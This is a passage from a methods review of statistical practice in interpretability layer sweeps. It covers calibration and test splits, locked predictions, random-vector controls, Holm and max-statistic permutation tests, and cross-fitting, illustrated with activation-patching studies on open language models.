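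A rule of this kind leaves every prompt free for the test, but it may miss the layer with the strongest effect. When the researchers edited the nine Llama layers one at a time, the score on a set of school maths problems fell by between 4.9 and 21.2 points, with the largest drop at layer 20. Choosing the layer with the largest drop would have meant checking layer 20's result on other problems. A weight-based rule protects against bias only if nobody tuned its thresholds, such as 2.5, to earlier behavioural results. The random changes affected the same layers as the real deletion, so they show that the directions matter but not that these layers matter more than others.

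### Making the record hard to change

A record made before the test is useful only if readers can trust its date. A layer sweep could use the procedure from *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), although that paper is not about interpretability. The researchers divided 500 discussion groups into 400 for calibration and 100 for testing, using a fixed calculation on each group's identifier so that nobody could choose which groups went into either split. They then registered the study with the Open Science Framework, a public archive, on 4 July 2026, before generating the test results. The registration included a digital fingerprint of each list, which would change if anyone later altered the list.

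A date that researchers assign themselves is weaker evidence. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) discloses that the time its plan was frozen is the author's own statement, though it falls between two other timestamps about five minutes apart. The paper also reports that its first experiment preceded the plan and so broke its own timing rule. Readers can therefore treat that experiment as exploratory and the later ones as planned.

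The record should also cover what will happen if a model can't do the task at all. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), one preliminary stage ended before its planned causal test because a 7-billion-parameter model failed the behavioural screen. The paper does not count that stage as causal evidence in either direction.

### Controls

A random-layer control tests whether patching the chosen layer has a larger effect than patching other layers. If layer 14 restores 0.60 and randomly drawn layers restore 0.55 on average, the patch works, but there is little evidence that layer 14 matters more than other layers. Agarwal and colleagues used a version of this control when they removed the contributions of five late layers together. In Llama and Qwen, the three largest effects on held-out cases each exceeded those of all 40 random sets of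 five layers. If the chosen set were no different from the random ones, it would rank first among the 41 only about 2 per cent of the time.

Random vectors test a different possibility, that any disturbance as large as the patch would change the output. A patch changes the residual stream by a vector Δ, the stored activation minus the current one. The control adds a random vector of the same length as Δ. The lengths must match after all scaling in the real run. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) ensures this by searching, on each prompt, for the strength that makes the actual change in the hidden state the required size. It does the same for its random directions.

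*Prune to Probe* (2026) rejects a case when random interventions substantially change the outcome, even if the real one changes it much more. Applying this rule to a layer test means setting a maximum random effect in the pass mark, because subtracting the random effect from the real one is not always enough. If the real patch restores 0.60 and a random vector of the same length restores 0.35, the gap of 0.25 looks large enough, but the output is sensitive to disturbance at that layer.

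Random vectors are still a weak comparison. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so it probably has little overlap with anything the model uses. A vector taken from an unrelated pair of prompts is a stricter comparison because it comes from states the model actually produces.

### Locked predictions about sign errors

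Agarwal and colleagues applied most of this procedure to five open models and two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. In the solutions they studied, the model writes one wrong sign and calculates correctly from there. They used a discovery batch of 1,000 cases as the calibration split and a held-out batch of 2,253 new cases as the test split.

They ranked layers by direct logit attribution, which measures how much a layer's MLP directly adds to the written sign's logit lead over the other sign. This score requires no patched runs. Their rule selected the two highest-scoring layers in the last quarter of the network, and a person reviewed the list before any intervention. The rule also placed control layers at 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of the model's depth. Apart from these controls, the rule could select only late layers, and the score ignores anything a layer contributes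 through later layers.

Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, the researchers locked their plans with git, a version-control system. Each locked version contained the layers, six predictions with numerical pass marks, and the held-out cases. Git takes its dates from the user's own computer, so an independent registry would be stronger evidence of when the plans were made. In the steering test, the researchers removed the component along a "minus sign" direction from the two layers' outputs and counted how often the written sign flipped. The table gives the results at the highest strength on held-out determinants.

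| Model | Frozen layers | Pass mark | Signs flipped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 55, 58 | at least 5% flipped | 18 of 66 (27%) | confirmed |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38, 39 | at least 20% flipped | 46 of 80 (58%) | confirmed |
| Phi-4-14B | 37, 39 | at most 10% flipped | 6 of 145 (4%) | confirmed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77, 79 | written sign loses more of its lead at each higher strength | 71 of 163 (44%) | confirmed, exploratory |
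| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75, 78 | same as for Llama | 6 of 25 (24%) | confirmed |

Every pass mark also required a random direction of the same size to have little or no effect. Steering failed for Phi, as the researchers had predicted.

They scored 29 predictions in total and reported 23 as confirmed, five as near misses and one as a miss. The 23 include Llama's steering test, which they added after the freeze and labelled exploratory. Without it, the count is 22 of 28. The miss was on Qwen. They had predicted in the plan that cases with a written plus and cases with a written minus would separate in a particular order at layers 75 and 78, but the order was reversed there and matched the prediction only at layer 79. A researcher without a locked plan could easily have reported layer 79 as the finding.

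The paper gives conflicting accounts of which layers the researchers froze for Gemma. One appendix says that they froze layers 55 and 58, that later results on the held-out data supported 58 and 60, and that Gemma's four near misses came from scoring the frozen pair. The main text says that they froze 58 and 60. The 18 flips in the table also equal the total that another appendix gives for steering at layers 58 and 60, so even Gemma's one confirmed prediction may not come from layers 55 and 58. If the first appendix is right, the strong Gemma effects in the main text come from layers chosen on the test data.

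For the other models, the choice of layer seems to have inflated the results little. The researchers also ran the steering test on most of the discovery data. Nine combinations of model and task, including Gemma's, have results on both discovery and held-out data, and in six of them wrong minus signs flipped more often on the held-out data. Little inflation is plausible because the rule ranked layers by attribution, without using flip results.

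### How test prompts leak into the choice

Even with separate splits, the test prompts can influence the result if a researcher chooses the layer on the calibration split but computes the steering direction from all the prompts. Suppose the direction is the average of 50 difference vectors, one per prompt pair. Because each vector is included in the average, each will have a component along the direction of about 1/√50, or 14 per cent, of its own length on average, even if the 50 vectors are unrelated noise. For new pairs, the average component is zero. An intervention along this direction may therefore work better on the pairs used to compute it than on any others. *Before Attention Sinks Form* avoids the problem by computing its direction from training data only and then freezing it.

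Dropping prompts because of their patched outcome is another leak. A researcher might remove every pair with negative recovery because the patch seems to have failed. If recovery is normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.4, this removes 23 per cent of the pairs and raises the mean to 0.46. If the true mean is zero and the standard deviation is the same, the remaining pairs still have a mean of 0.32.

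A researcher may still filter on unpatched behaviour, for example by keeping only landmarks that the model places in the right city without intervention, because that rule doesn't depend on how a pair responds to the patch. *Encoded Early, Used Late* similarly excludes combinations of layer and conversational turn where the two unpatched runs differ by less than 0.05, because the recovery score is unstable when the gap is that small. This removed 20.1 per cent of the combinations.

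Such a filter changes the population, sometimes drastically. Agarwal and colleagues steered only errors where the written sign's lead peaked after layer 5 in the unpatched run. For Qwen's held-out determinants, this excluded 48 of 73 wrongly written minus signs. The flip rate of 24 per cent is a fair estimate only for the remaining 25.

The most tempting way to leak test data into the choice of layer is to return to the sweep after a failed test. If layer 14 fails, the researcher looks at the curve again, tries layer 17 on the same test split, and then perhaps layer 11. If no layer has an effect and the results are independent, five attempts at the 5 per cent level give at least one false pass 23 per cent of the time. Results from similar layers are correlated, which lowers the figure, but the researcher is still using the test split as a second calibration split. Agarwal and colleagues state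 the right rule for held-out runs: "a technical crash may be restarted, a disliked result may not".

### When two splits are not enough

A researcher whose chosen layer fails on the test split needs a third split to test another layer. The same is true of a researcher who runs several complete pipelines on the test split, perhaps with different ways of corrupting the prompt, and wants to report the best one. Both researchers use the test results to make a choice, so an unbiased estimate for the layer or pipeline they choose has to come from new prompts.

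If the researcher fits a steering direction at every layer and then ranks the layers by how well the directions work on the same prompts, the ranking will favour layers where the direction happened to fit noise. The final test stays fair, but the chosen layer may be mediocre. Fitting on one part of the calibration data and ranking on another gives a better choice. With little data, the researcher can instead cross-validate within the calibration split, as Bajwa and Poesio did to choose detection layers.

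### Dividing 200 pairs

Suppose the best layer has a true lead of 0.10 over one serious rival, and the difference between the two layers has a standard deviation of 0.30 from pair to pair. With 50 calibration pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.30/√50 = 0.042. The lead is then 2.36 standard errors, so the rival will come out ahead about 1 per cent of the time.

| Calibration pairs | Test pairs | Chance of choosing the rival | 95% interval at the chosen layer |
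|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 175 | 5% | ±0.059 |
| 50 | 150 | 1% | ±0.064 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04% | ±0.078 |

The last column again uses a standard deviation of 0.4 for recovery itself. Moving from 25 to 50 calibration pairs loses little precision and removes most of the risk of choosing the wrong layer. Moving from 50 to 100 widens the interval by more than a fifth to prevent an error that was already rare. The risk is higher with several rivals. If five rivals each trail by 0.10, a wrong choice is at most five times as likely, or about 5 per cent with 50 calibration pairs.

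If the researcher chooses the weaker rival by mistake, the measured effect will be smaller, but the test of that rival will still be valid. With a lead of only 0.03 and 50 calibration pairs, this mistake will happen 24 per cent of the time and reduce the effect by only 0.03 when it does. Whatever the size of the lead, the average loss with one rival never exceeds about 0.007, far less than the test's margin of error.

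So the best way to divide the data depends on the claim. A quarter of the data is ample for calibration if the claim is that a patch at some layer restores at least half of the difference. A researcher who wants to claim that layer 14 beats layer 15 has to test the difference between them on the test split. With 150 test pairs and a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95 per cent interval for that difference is ±0.048, which is too wide to detect a lead of 0.03 reliably.

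### The objection that splitting wastes scarce data

Using all 200 pairs both to choose the layer and to estimate its effect would narrow the interval from ±0.064 to ±0.055, but it would also bias the estimate upward. If 32 layers have equal true effects, this selection bias is about 0.06 when their errors are independent and 0.02 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The bias is therefore roughly two to seven times as large as the 0.009 reduction in the interval's half-width.

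Prompts about landmarks are also easy to write. The objection is stronger when the cases are rare events, such as a model's own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues had Gemma solve 4,050 determinants to obtain 218 usable sign errors. For Qwen on integration by parts, they had 36 errors, of which they used 10 for discovery and held out 26. With 10 calibration cases, the rival in the example above would win about 15 per cent of the time. With 26 test cases, the interval would be ±0.15. Testing on all 36 would narrow it only to ±0.13, which is still wide.

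A researcher who can't get more cases can take the layer from an earlier paper, or choose it with a rule that uses only the model's weights, and use every case for the test. Cross-fitting, which rotates the calibration and test roles among the splits, also lets every case contribute to the estimate.

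## Valid tests without a single split

A calibration split protects a layer sweep against lucky passes and overstated effects, but it leaves fewer prompts for the test. Several alternatives use every prompt in the test. Some correct only the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the patch has no effect. Others also correct the estimated effect size.

### Bonferroni and Holm

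Holm's correction is slightly more generous than Bonferroni's, which holds all 32 layers to the same threshold of 0.05/32. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, and stops at the first failure. For m tests, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives the rule for the k-th smallest p-value as

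p(k) ≤ 0.05 / (m − k + 1)

Neither correction assumes that the layers' results are independent, and neither reduces the overstated effect. Both require the top layer's p-value to be below 0.05/32, so Holm helps only a researcher who wants to claim effects at several layers.

The researcher also has to count the right tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a family of tests as a set from which one could have chosen a winner, and excludes any hypothesis fixed in advance. By that rule, a researcher who sweeps 32 layers with two ways of corrupting the prompt and reports the best result has a family of 64 tests.

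### The max-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the layers rise and fall together. The max-statistic permutation test uses the data to estimate how high the best of the 32 layers would score if the patch did nothing. It comes from brain imaging, where *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is an introduction with worked examples. For a layer sweep, it works like this:

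1. For each prompt pair, measure the patch's effect at every layer relative to a control, such as a patch at a random layer. This gives a row of 32 numbers per pair.
2. At each layer, divide the average effect by its standard error to get the layer's t. Record the largest of the 32.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all 32 numbers in that pair's row. Then recompute the 32 values of t and record the largest.
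4. Repeat step 3 many times, and count the original data as one of the repeats.
5. The top layer's p-value is the share of recorded maxima that are at least as large as the original one.

If the patch has no effect, a pair is as likely to show +0.3 as −0.3, so the flipped data was just as likely to occur. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan analysis, explains that checking the maximum is enough because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest statistic crosses the threshold.

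One coin toss sets the sign of a pair's effects at all 32 layers, which preserves the correlation between layers. If a pair has effects of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 at layers 13 to 15, flipping changes them to −0.5, −0.6 and −0.5. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.9 and the sample is large, the top layer has to reach about 2.2 standard errors to pass at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 3.0 under Bonferroni. Separate coin tosses for each layer would treat the layers as independent and raise the threshold to about 3.0.

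Flipping signs requires independent units whose errors are symmetric around zero, as Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) set out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. The symmetry can fail in patching. If a useless patch helps a few pairs a lot and slightly harms all the others, the flipped data will not resemble anything the experiment could have produced.

Winkler and colleagues also recommend using a statistic such as t rather than the raw effect, because the test compares all locations with the same set of maxima. If recovery at layer 30 varies three times as much between pairs as it does elsewhere, most of the raw maxima will come from layer 30. A small but steady effect at layer 14 would then have to exceed layer 30's noise to be significant.

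The number of independent units limits how small the p-value can be. Twelve units allow 2¹² = 4,096 sign patterns, so the smallest p-value is 1/4,096. Four units allow only 16 patterns and a smallest p-value of 0.0625, so no layer could pass at the 5 per cent level.

A layer that passes the test has an effect, but the test does not show that this effect is larger than those of neighbouring layers. It also does not reduce the measured effect size.

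### A sweep for demographic identity in Mistral-7B

Some researchers use a language model in place of survey respondents and tell it which groups each respondent belongs to. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) looked for the layers of Mistral-7B at which this information affects the answers.

Each prompt described a respondent by two attributes, such as age group and political party, and then asked a multiple-choice question from the Pew American Trends Panel, a series of US opinion surveys. Robbani ran the question once for a recipient group and once for a donor group. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads that work in parallel. Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in the recipient's run with those from the donor's, one layer at a time, at the point where the prompt states the identity.

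The outcome was how far the patch moved the model's predicted answers towards the donor group's real answers. Robbani measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far it has to move along the answer scale. The control was a patch at a randomly chosen layer.

The study covered six types of group, with 12 donor–recipient pairs per type and 20 questions per pair, giving 240 items per type. Robbani picked the questions on which the two groups' real answers differed most, so the choice did not depend on patching results. For each item, Robbani patched all 32 layers.

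| Attributes that define the groups | 240 items: top layer and p | 12 pairs: largest t and p | 12 pairs: layer 11 named beforehand, t and p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | layer 11, 0.0005 | 3.22, 0.066 | 3.22, 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | layer 1, 0.0005 | 2.94, 0.122 | 0.68, 0.27 |
| Age and party | layer 15, 0.015 | 2.37, 0.266 | 1.93, 0.022 |
| Religion and party | layer 8, 0.036 | 2.58, 0.210 | 1.11, 0.15 |
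| Education and income | layer 9, 0.14 | 1.57, 0.822 | 0.75, 0.23 |
| Race and party | layer 14, 0.18 | 2.00, 0.524 | 1.28, 0.11 |

The p-values in the second and third columns come from the max-statistic test. When Robbani treated the 240 items as independent, four of the six types passed. With the 12 pairs as units, none passed, and the lowest p-value was 0.066. In four of the six types, a different layer ranked first.

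Robbani is right to treat the pair-level results as the main ones. The 20 questions for a pair involve the same two groups and the same descriptions of them, so anything peculiar to the pair can affect all 20. For race and ideology, t at layer 11 fell from 4.55 to 3.22 when the analysis moved from items to pairs. The average effect is the same in both analyses, so its variance must have doubled. A correlation of only 0.05 between questions in the same pair is enough to cause this, because each question shares its pair with 19 others and the variance is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or about 2.

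With only 12 independent units per type, the test can also miss real effects. Robbani says that the experiment is too small to confirm that one candidate beats the 31 others, and that a follow-up needs more pairs rather than more questions.

### The same t with two p-values

For race and ideology, layer 11 has t = 3.22. The p-value is 0.0020 if Robbani names that layer beforehand, but 0.066 if Robbani finds it by searching.

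Twelve pairs have 4,096 possible patterns of signs. Layer 11 reaches a t of at least 3.22 in 8 of them, so the probability that it would do this well by luck is 8/4,096, or 0.0020. At least one of the 32 layers reaches that t in about 270 patterns, so the probability that some layer would is about 270/4,096, or 0.066. Both probabilities are correct, and the second is larger because a researcher who searches could have reported any of the other 31 layers.

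A researcher who names layer 11 beforehand can't switch to another layer after seeing the results. For race and religion, layer 8 had the strongest result (t = 2.94), but the test of layer 11 gave t = 0.68 and p = 0.27. Someone committed to layer 11 would have had to report the nonsignificant result.

Allowing for correlation between layers did not make the max-statistic test more lenient than Bonferroni in this case. The Bonferroni p-value is 32 × 8/4,096 = 0.0625, slightly below the max-statistic test's 0.066. This is because the max-statistic test compares values of t, and a t of 3.22 arose by chance more often at the average layer than at layer 11.

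### How Robbani came to notice layers 11 and 1

The p-value of 0.0020 is valid only if patching results for race and ideology did not influence the choice of layer 11. Earlier in the study, Robbani scored all 1,024 attention heads for fidelity, which is how closely the distances between groups in a head's activations match the differences between the groups' real opinions. Head 16 in layer 11 repeatedly ranked in the top ten for different types of group. Robbani then patched layer 11 for three types, which did not include race or ideology, before sweeping all the layers.

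Robbani did not use patching results for race and ideology to choose layer 11, but did use fidelity scores for those types of group. Choosing a layer by one score can still bias another score if their errors are correlated. Robbani acknowledges that fixing the head prevents a separate choice for each type of group but doesn't remove the selection involved in first noticing that head, and that nobody has yet run a preregistered replication.

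The case for layer 1 is weaker. Robbani noticed it during the first sweep, which covered three types, including race and religion. Its p-value of 0.016 for race and religion therefore comes partly from the data that led Robbani to it. For the three types added later, layer 1 was fixed in advance, and its p-values were 0.033, 0.12 and 0.77.

Testing six types at two layers makes a family of 12 tests. Under Holm's rule, the smallest p-value, 0.0020, is significant because it is below 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The next smallest, 0.016, is above 0.05/11 = 0.0045, so only the layer 11 result for race and ideology is significant.

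The patch's effect is small in absolute terms. It achieved 42 per cent of the shift that Robbani got by replacing the whole identity in the prompt, but that full replacement moved the answers by only 0.0176, compared with an average prediction error of about 0.37. The 42 per cent may also be too high, because fixing the layer prevented selection only among layers, and race and ideology had the strongest layer-11 result of the six types. The study has one author, who ran the patching experiments on only one model.

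Using a layer chosen in another model also gives a valid test, though that layer may be a poor choice. Robbani found a head in layer 33 of 36 in Qwen3-8B-Base that tracks opinion differences across most types of group. The comparable head in Mistral-7B is in layer 11 of 32. A researcher who applied the relative depth from one model to the other would have tested the wrong part of the network.

### Large shifts and steady shifts

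The layer with the largest average effect can differ from the layer with the largest t. Robbani describes three types in which the layer with the largest raw shift failed the max-statistic test. For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 moved the answers most but failed, while layer 8 passed. For race and religion, layers 7 and 10 failed with shifts of 0.0030 and 0.0026, while layer 1 passed with a shift of 0.0010. Education and income produced the largest shift in the paper, but no layer passed for that type.

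Robbani concludes that reporting only average shifts would have produced three wrong localisations. That is too strong, because layers 8 and 1 passed only when the 240 items were treated as independent, and they fail as well when pairs are the units. The layers with the largest average shifts lacked support, but the data do not show that the steadier layers were the right ones.

### Cross-fitting

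To cross-fit 200 pairs, a researcher could divide them into four folds of 50, choose the layer using three folds, measure its effect on the fourth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Each pair then has one score, measured at a layer the researcher chose without using that pair.

The average of these scores is free of selection bias, so cross-fitting corrects the effect size. If the same layer is chosen in all four folds, the 95 per cent interval is about ±0.055, compared with ±0.064 for a single split with 150 test pairs. But if layer 14 is chosen in three folds and layer 17 in one, the average combines scores from two layers. It then measures the effect of choosing a layer and patching it, rather than the effect of patching layer 14. A researcher should therefore report how often each layer was chosen.

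Robbani used two related methods to correct the fidelity scores. One chose a head on three wordings of the prompt and scored it on the fourth, in rotation. The other chose a head on a random half of the groups and scored it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. For age and party, the best of the 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey data, which the corrections reduced to between 0.59 and 0.63. For religion and party, the correlation fell from 0.60 to between 0.50 and 0.52. Selection bias may not explain the whole drop, since the 0.74 and 0.60 come from an average over four wordings, which is less noisy than a single wording. Rotating the wordings also uses the same groups for choosing and scoring, so only the half-splits correct for luck in the sample of groups.

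The choice of head was more stable for religion and party, where head 16 in layer 11 was chosen in 87 of the 200 splits, than for race and religion, where no head was chosen in more than 22.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) rotated over random seeds. They gave OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the residual stream at the words of one of them, and then asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also tested whether a probe could identify that sentence from the residual stream at the last token. They varied the layer where they added the vector, the vector's strength, and the layer the probe read.

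Each of three seeds supplied 40 passages with their own added vectors. The researchers chose the settings on two seeds, scored them on the third, and rotated. In the 32-billion-parameter model before any training, with a vector of twice the typical length added at layer 0, the probe found the altered sentence 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. The researchers chose to read layer 60 in all three rotations. When the choice is the same in every rotation, the cross-fitted average equals the ordinary average at that layer. The agreement still shows that the choice did not depend on one particular seed.

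In the paper's main comparison, the probe instead reads layer 24, and the injected vector is four times the typical length. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Rubin and colleagues disclose that they chose this setting after examining the sweep, so layer 24 is fixed only in that it stays the same throughout training. The gap of 87 percentage points is far too large for this choice to explain. The finished model's own answers were also most accurate at the chosen injection layer and strength, so that part of the choice did not favour the probe.

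The error bars in cross-fitting also need care. Each seed helps choose the settings for the other two, and Rubin and colleagues warn against treating the three scores as independent experiments. Sentences from the same pool of 100 also recur across seeds, so the held-out scores don't cover new sentences. A researcher can get a valid p-value from cross-fitting by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, for every pattern of sign flips.

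In another experiment, on networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues did name the main probe layer in advance. They ran eight tests per seed, each with 199 random relabellings, and applied Holm's correction. The smallest possible p-value was 1/200 = 0.005, just below Holm's strictest threshold of 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and all the tests passed. With 11 tests per seed, the strictest threshold would have been about 0.0045, so no test could have passed, however strong the effect.

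### Intervals that hold for all layers at once

A researcher can also widen the confidence intervals until all 32 are likely to contain their true values at once. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 3.16 standard errors on either side of the average, up from 1.96. In the earlier example with 50 pairs, this widens the interval from ±0.11 to ±0.18. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, about 2.5 standard errors are enough, which gives ±0.14.

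The researcher can then choose any layer for any reason, and the interval will contain its true effect in at least 95 per cent of experiments. For a top layer with a measured effect of 0.42, the Bonferroni interval runs from 0.24 to 0.60, which includes the true value of 0.30. The interval is still centred on 0.42, so the point estimate remains overstated.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the interval is more likely to miss the true effect when the researcher has picked the wrong layer. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated candidates of which one had a true effect of four standard errors and the rest had none. The 90 per cent Bonferroni intervals contained the winner's true effect 98.3 per cent of the time, but only 81.1 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate won.

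For this reason, Neufeld and colleagues prefer intervals that stay valid whichever candidate wins. One way to get them is to calculate how the winner's score would vary if it had to exceed the runner-up's. Suppose the top layer scores 0.42, with a standard error of 0.057 and independent errors. If the runner-up scores 0.20, the conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary one, 0.31 to 0.53. If the runner-up scores 0.40, the conditional interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.52. This method corrects both the p-value and the effect size, but the interval is too wide to be very informative when several layers are nearly tied, as they often are in a sweep. The method also requires a selection rule that the researcher can write down exactly, so it doesn't work if the researcher chose the layer by looking informally at the curve.

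Estimating the winner's effect and identifying the best candidate are separate tasks, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes for randomised experiments. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) develops intervals for the winner's effect and extends the approach to inferring which candidate is truly best. When several layers have similar effects, a set that probably contains the best layer would be more useful than a single choice.

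### Publishing the whole curve

A researcher who doesn't need to name a single layer can plot all 32 averages with simultaneous intervals. This avoids selection bias because the researcher hasn't selected a layer. If the intervals at layers 10 to 20 all lie above zero, the researcher can claim an effect at each of those layers. The bias returns if a reader later quotes the peak as the model's recovery, although the wider intervals limit how much this misleads.

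Averages over blocks of layers are easier to summarise. Robbani divided Mistral's 32 layers into quarters and averaged the fidelity of all the heads in each. For age and party, the averages were 0.36, 0.47, 0.42 and 0.42 from the first quarter to the last. The first quarter had the lowest average for all six types. Equal quarters don't depend on the data, but a block drawn around the visible peak would.

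### Which method to use

| Situation | Method | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work or a rule already names a layer | Fixed layer | valid without correction for layers | unbiased |
| Only the layers' p-values are available | Bonferroni or Holm | corrected | still too high |
| Effects are available for every independent unit at every layer | Max-statistic permutation test | corrected | still too high |
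| Data are scarce and the size of the effect matters | Cross-fitting | needs a permutation test of the whole procedure | corrected, but may average over several layers |
| Readers may want to pick any layer | Simultaneous intervals | corrected | range corrected, central estimate still too high |
| One layer is far ahead and the selection rule is exact | Conditional interval | corrected | corrected |
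| The claim doesn't depend on a single layer | Whole curve or preset blocks | needs correction if the researcher tests each layer | unbiased at each layer until someone picks the peak |

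## What happened when results were rechecked on separate data

Several recent studies chose a layer, site or direction on one set of data and scored it on another. Some of their findings disappeared on the new data, while others hardly changed.

### A professor's wrong answer

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* includes a search for where a misleading hint takes effect in DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model. The researchers compared the model's answers to 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. With the hint, the model gave the professor's answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the hint. On one of these, about a speech by Pope Urban II, the model changed its answer from pilgrimages to trade routes.

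The researchers then patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured recovery, the share of the correct answer's lead over the professor's answer that the patch restored, and set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Such a patch might help on any question, so they also patched controls, which were questions where the hint had not changed the answer. Each test compared average recovery on the questions where the hint had changed the answer with average recovery on the controls.

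Only one of seven such tests, the scan, favoured the changed cases. In the scan, the researchers tried six layers and the last 24 token positions on 33 changed cases and 33 controls, and picked the sites where the two groups differed most. When they patched the best sites together, recovery was lower in the changed cases than in the controls. It was also lower in the changed cases in the held-out test, where they chose the sites without one fold of the changed cases and then scored them on that fold and its matched controls.

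The scan's positive result is very weak evidence, because a scan of 144 sites (six layers by 24 positions) would almost always produce one even if no site mattered. If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.074, and the largest of 144 independent differences would average about 0.19 by chance. Results at neighbouring sites are correlated, so the real average is probably lower, but the best site would still nearly always show higher recovery in the changed cases.

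The reversal can't be attributed to selection bias alone, because the intervention changed along with the data. The scan patched one site at a time, while the held-out test patched several at once. The negative results also don't show that the hint works through some other part of the model, or that these sites matter less in the changed cases. The paper warns against the second conclusion because the gap between the two unpatched runs differs between the groups. For example, if the hint lowers the correct answer's lead from 4 to −3 in a changed case and a patch raises it by 2.1, recovery is 2.1/7 = 0.3. If the hint lowers the lead only from 4 to 3.5 in a control, a patch that raises it by 0.5 has a recovery of 1, even though it moved the lead less than a quarter as far.

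### A cross-fitted test that still leaks

One of the seven tests used cross-fitting to choose layers. For each fold, the researchers picked candidate layers using only cases outside that fold. But they then used each case's own patching results to choose the best layer and position for measuring that case's recovery.

Suppose patches have no effect on average, but recovery varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of ten independent sites will then show an average recovery of about 0.31, or about 0.6 if the standard deviation is 0.4. Taking the best site in the controls as well does not cancel this bias, because the bias is larger in the group with more variable recoveries. In this experiment that could easily be the controls, because the gap between their unpatched runs may be small.

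A high score on such a test would also be hard to interpret, because each case can have a different best site. Even a recovery of 0.9 would not show that any one site carries the hint's influence. A proper cross-fitted test would fix one site or set of sites before scoring any case in the fold.

### Separating the direction but not the layer

Another experiment in the paper mostly separated the choice of probe from the test, and its result held narrowly. DeepSeek-14B had analysed 200 samples of computer code for security flaws. The researchers trained probes at six layers to detect whether an analysis claimed to have found a flaw, and the probe at layer 28 performed best. They refitted this probe without 59 of the samples. Then, as the model analysed those 59 again, they replaced the part of its activations along the probe's direction with an average value.

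The model's verdict changed in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (p = 0.051). The model had originally claimed to find a flaw in 27 analyses, and that claim disappeared in 13 of them, also more than with random directions (p = 0.034). The researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases, because the other 23 lacked a readable verdict in at least one run.

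The researchers took the direction from other cases, but they had chosen layer 28 using all 200. They disclose a related overlap in their check of the probes on 50 correctly solved cases, which they say is not independent validation because they had also used those cases to choose the layer. The overlap probably adds little bias to the ablation experiment, because the researchers considered only six layers and ranked them by probe accuracy, not by the effect of the ablation. The p-values are a greater worry, since both are fairly close to 0.05 and the researchers did not correct them for multiple tests.

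### Eight components and eight test cases

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied a small transformer with eight layers and 25.7 million parameters, trained on artificial worlds in which a program sets every cause and effect. In the test worlds, raising one variable, X, raises another, Y. But a hidden third factor makes Y tend to be low when X is high, so someone who only observed the two would wrongly guess that raising X lowers Y.

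The model read records of ordinary observations and of experiments in which X had been set by hand, then predicted Y for a new setting of X. In 19 of 50 worlds, it got the direction backwards. Replacing the numbers in the observation records with zeros removed most of these errors.

Xun patched activations from the run with zeros into the ordinary run to find where the observations influence the predictions. Recovery, which Xun calls the release ratio, is 1 when the patch changes the predictions as much as the zeros did. Xun set the pass thresholds for each stage before collecting that stage's data, and split the 19 worlds into 10 for development and 9 held out. After Xun excluded worlds where the two unpatched runs barely differed, each group had 8 left.

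In one stage, Xun searched for individual attention heads and MLPs responsible for the effect. The eight best components on the development worlds had a combined recovery of only 0.20 on the held-out worlds (95 per cent interval −0.43 to 0.67). This was 0.25 higher than for random components, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19), and Xun recorded the test as failed.

The paper gives no combined recovery for the eight components on the development worlds, so we can't tell how far the result fell. The held-out result is also too imprecise to rule the components out, because they might do nothing or account for two-thirds of the effect. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.2 would take roughly 60 usable worlds. At the rate of usable worlds seen here, Xun would need to generate about 180 test worlds, which should be easy because a program creates them.

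### A result about positions that held

Xun's broader finding held up much better. On the development worlds, patching the whole residual stream at the positions of the observation records gave a recovery of 1.01 to 1.04 at layers 0 to 3, and 0.81 to 0.92 at layers 4 to 6. Patching the other positions gave at most 0.36. Xun then trained the model again from a different random starting point. In 17 of the 18 worlds that the second model got backwards, patching the observation positions gave a recovery of 0.98 at layer 2 and 0.94 at layer 3.

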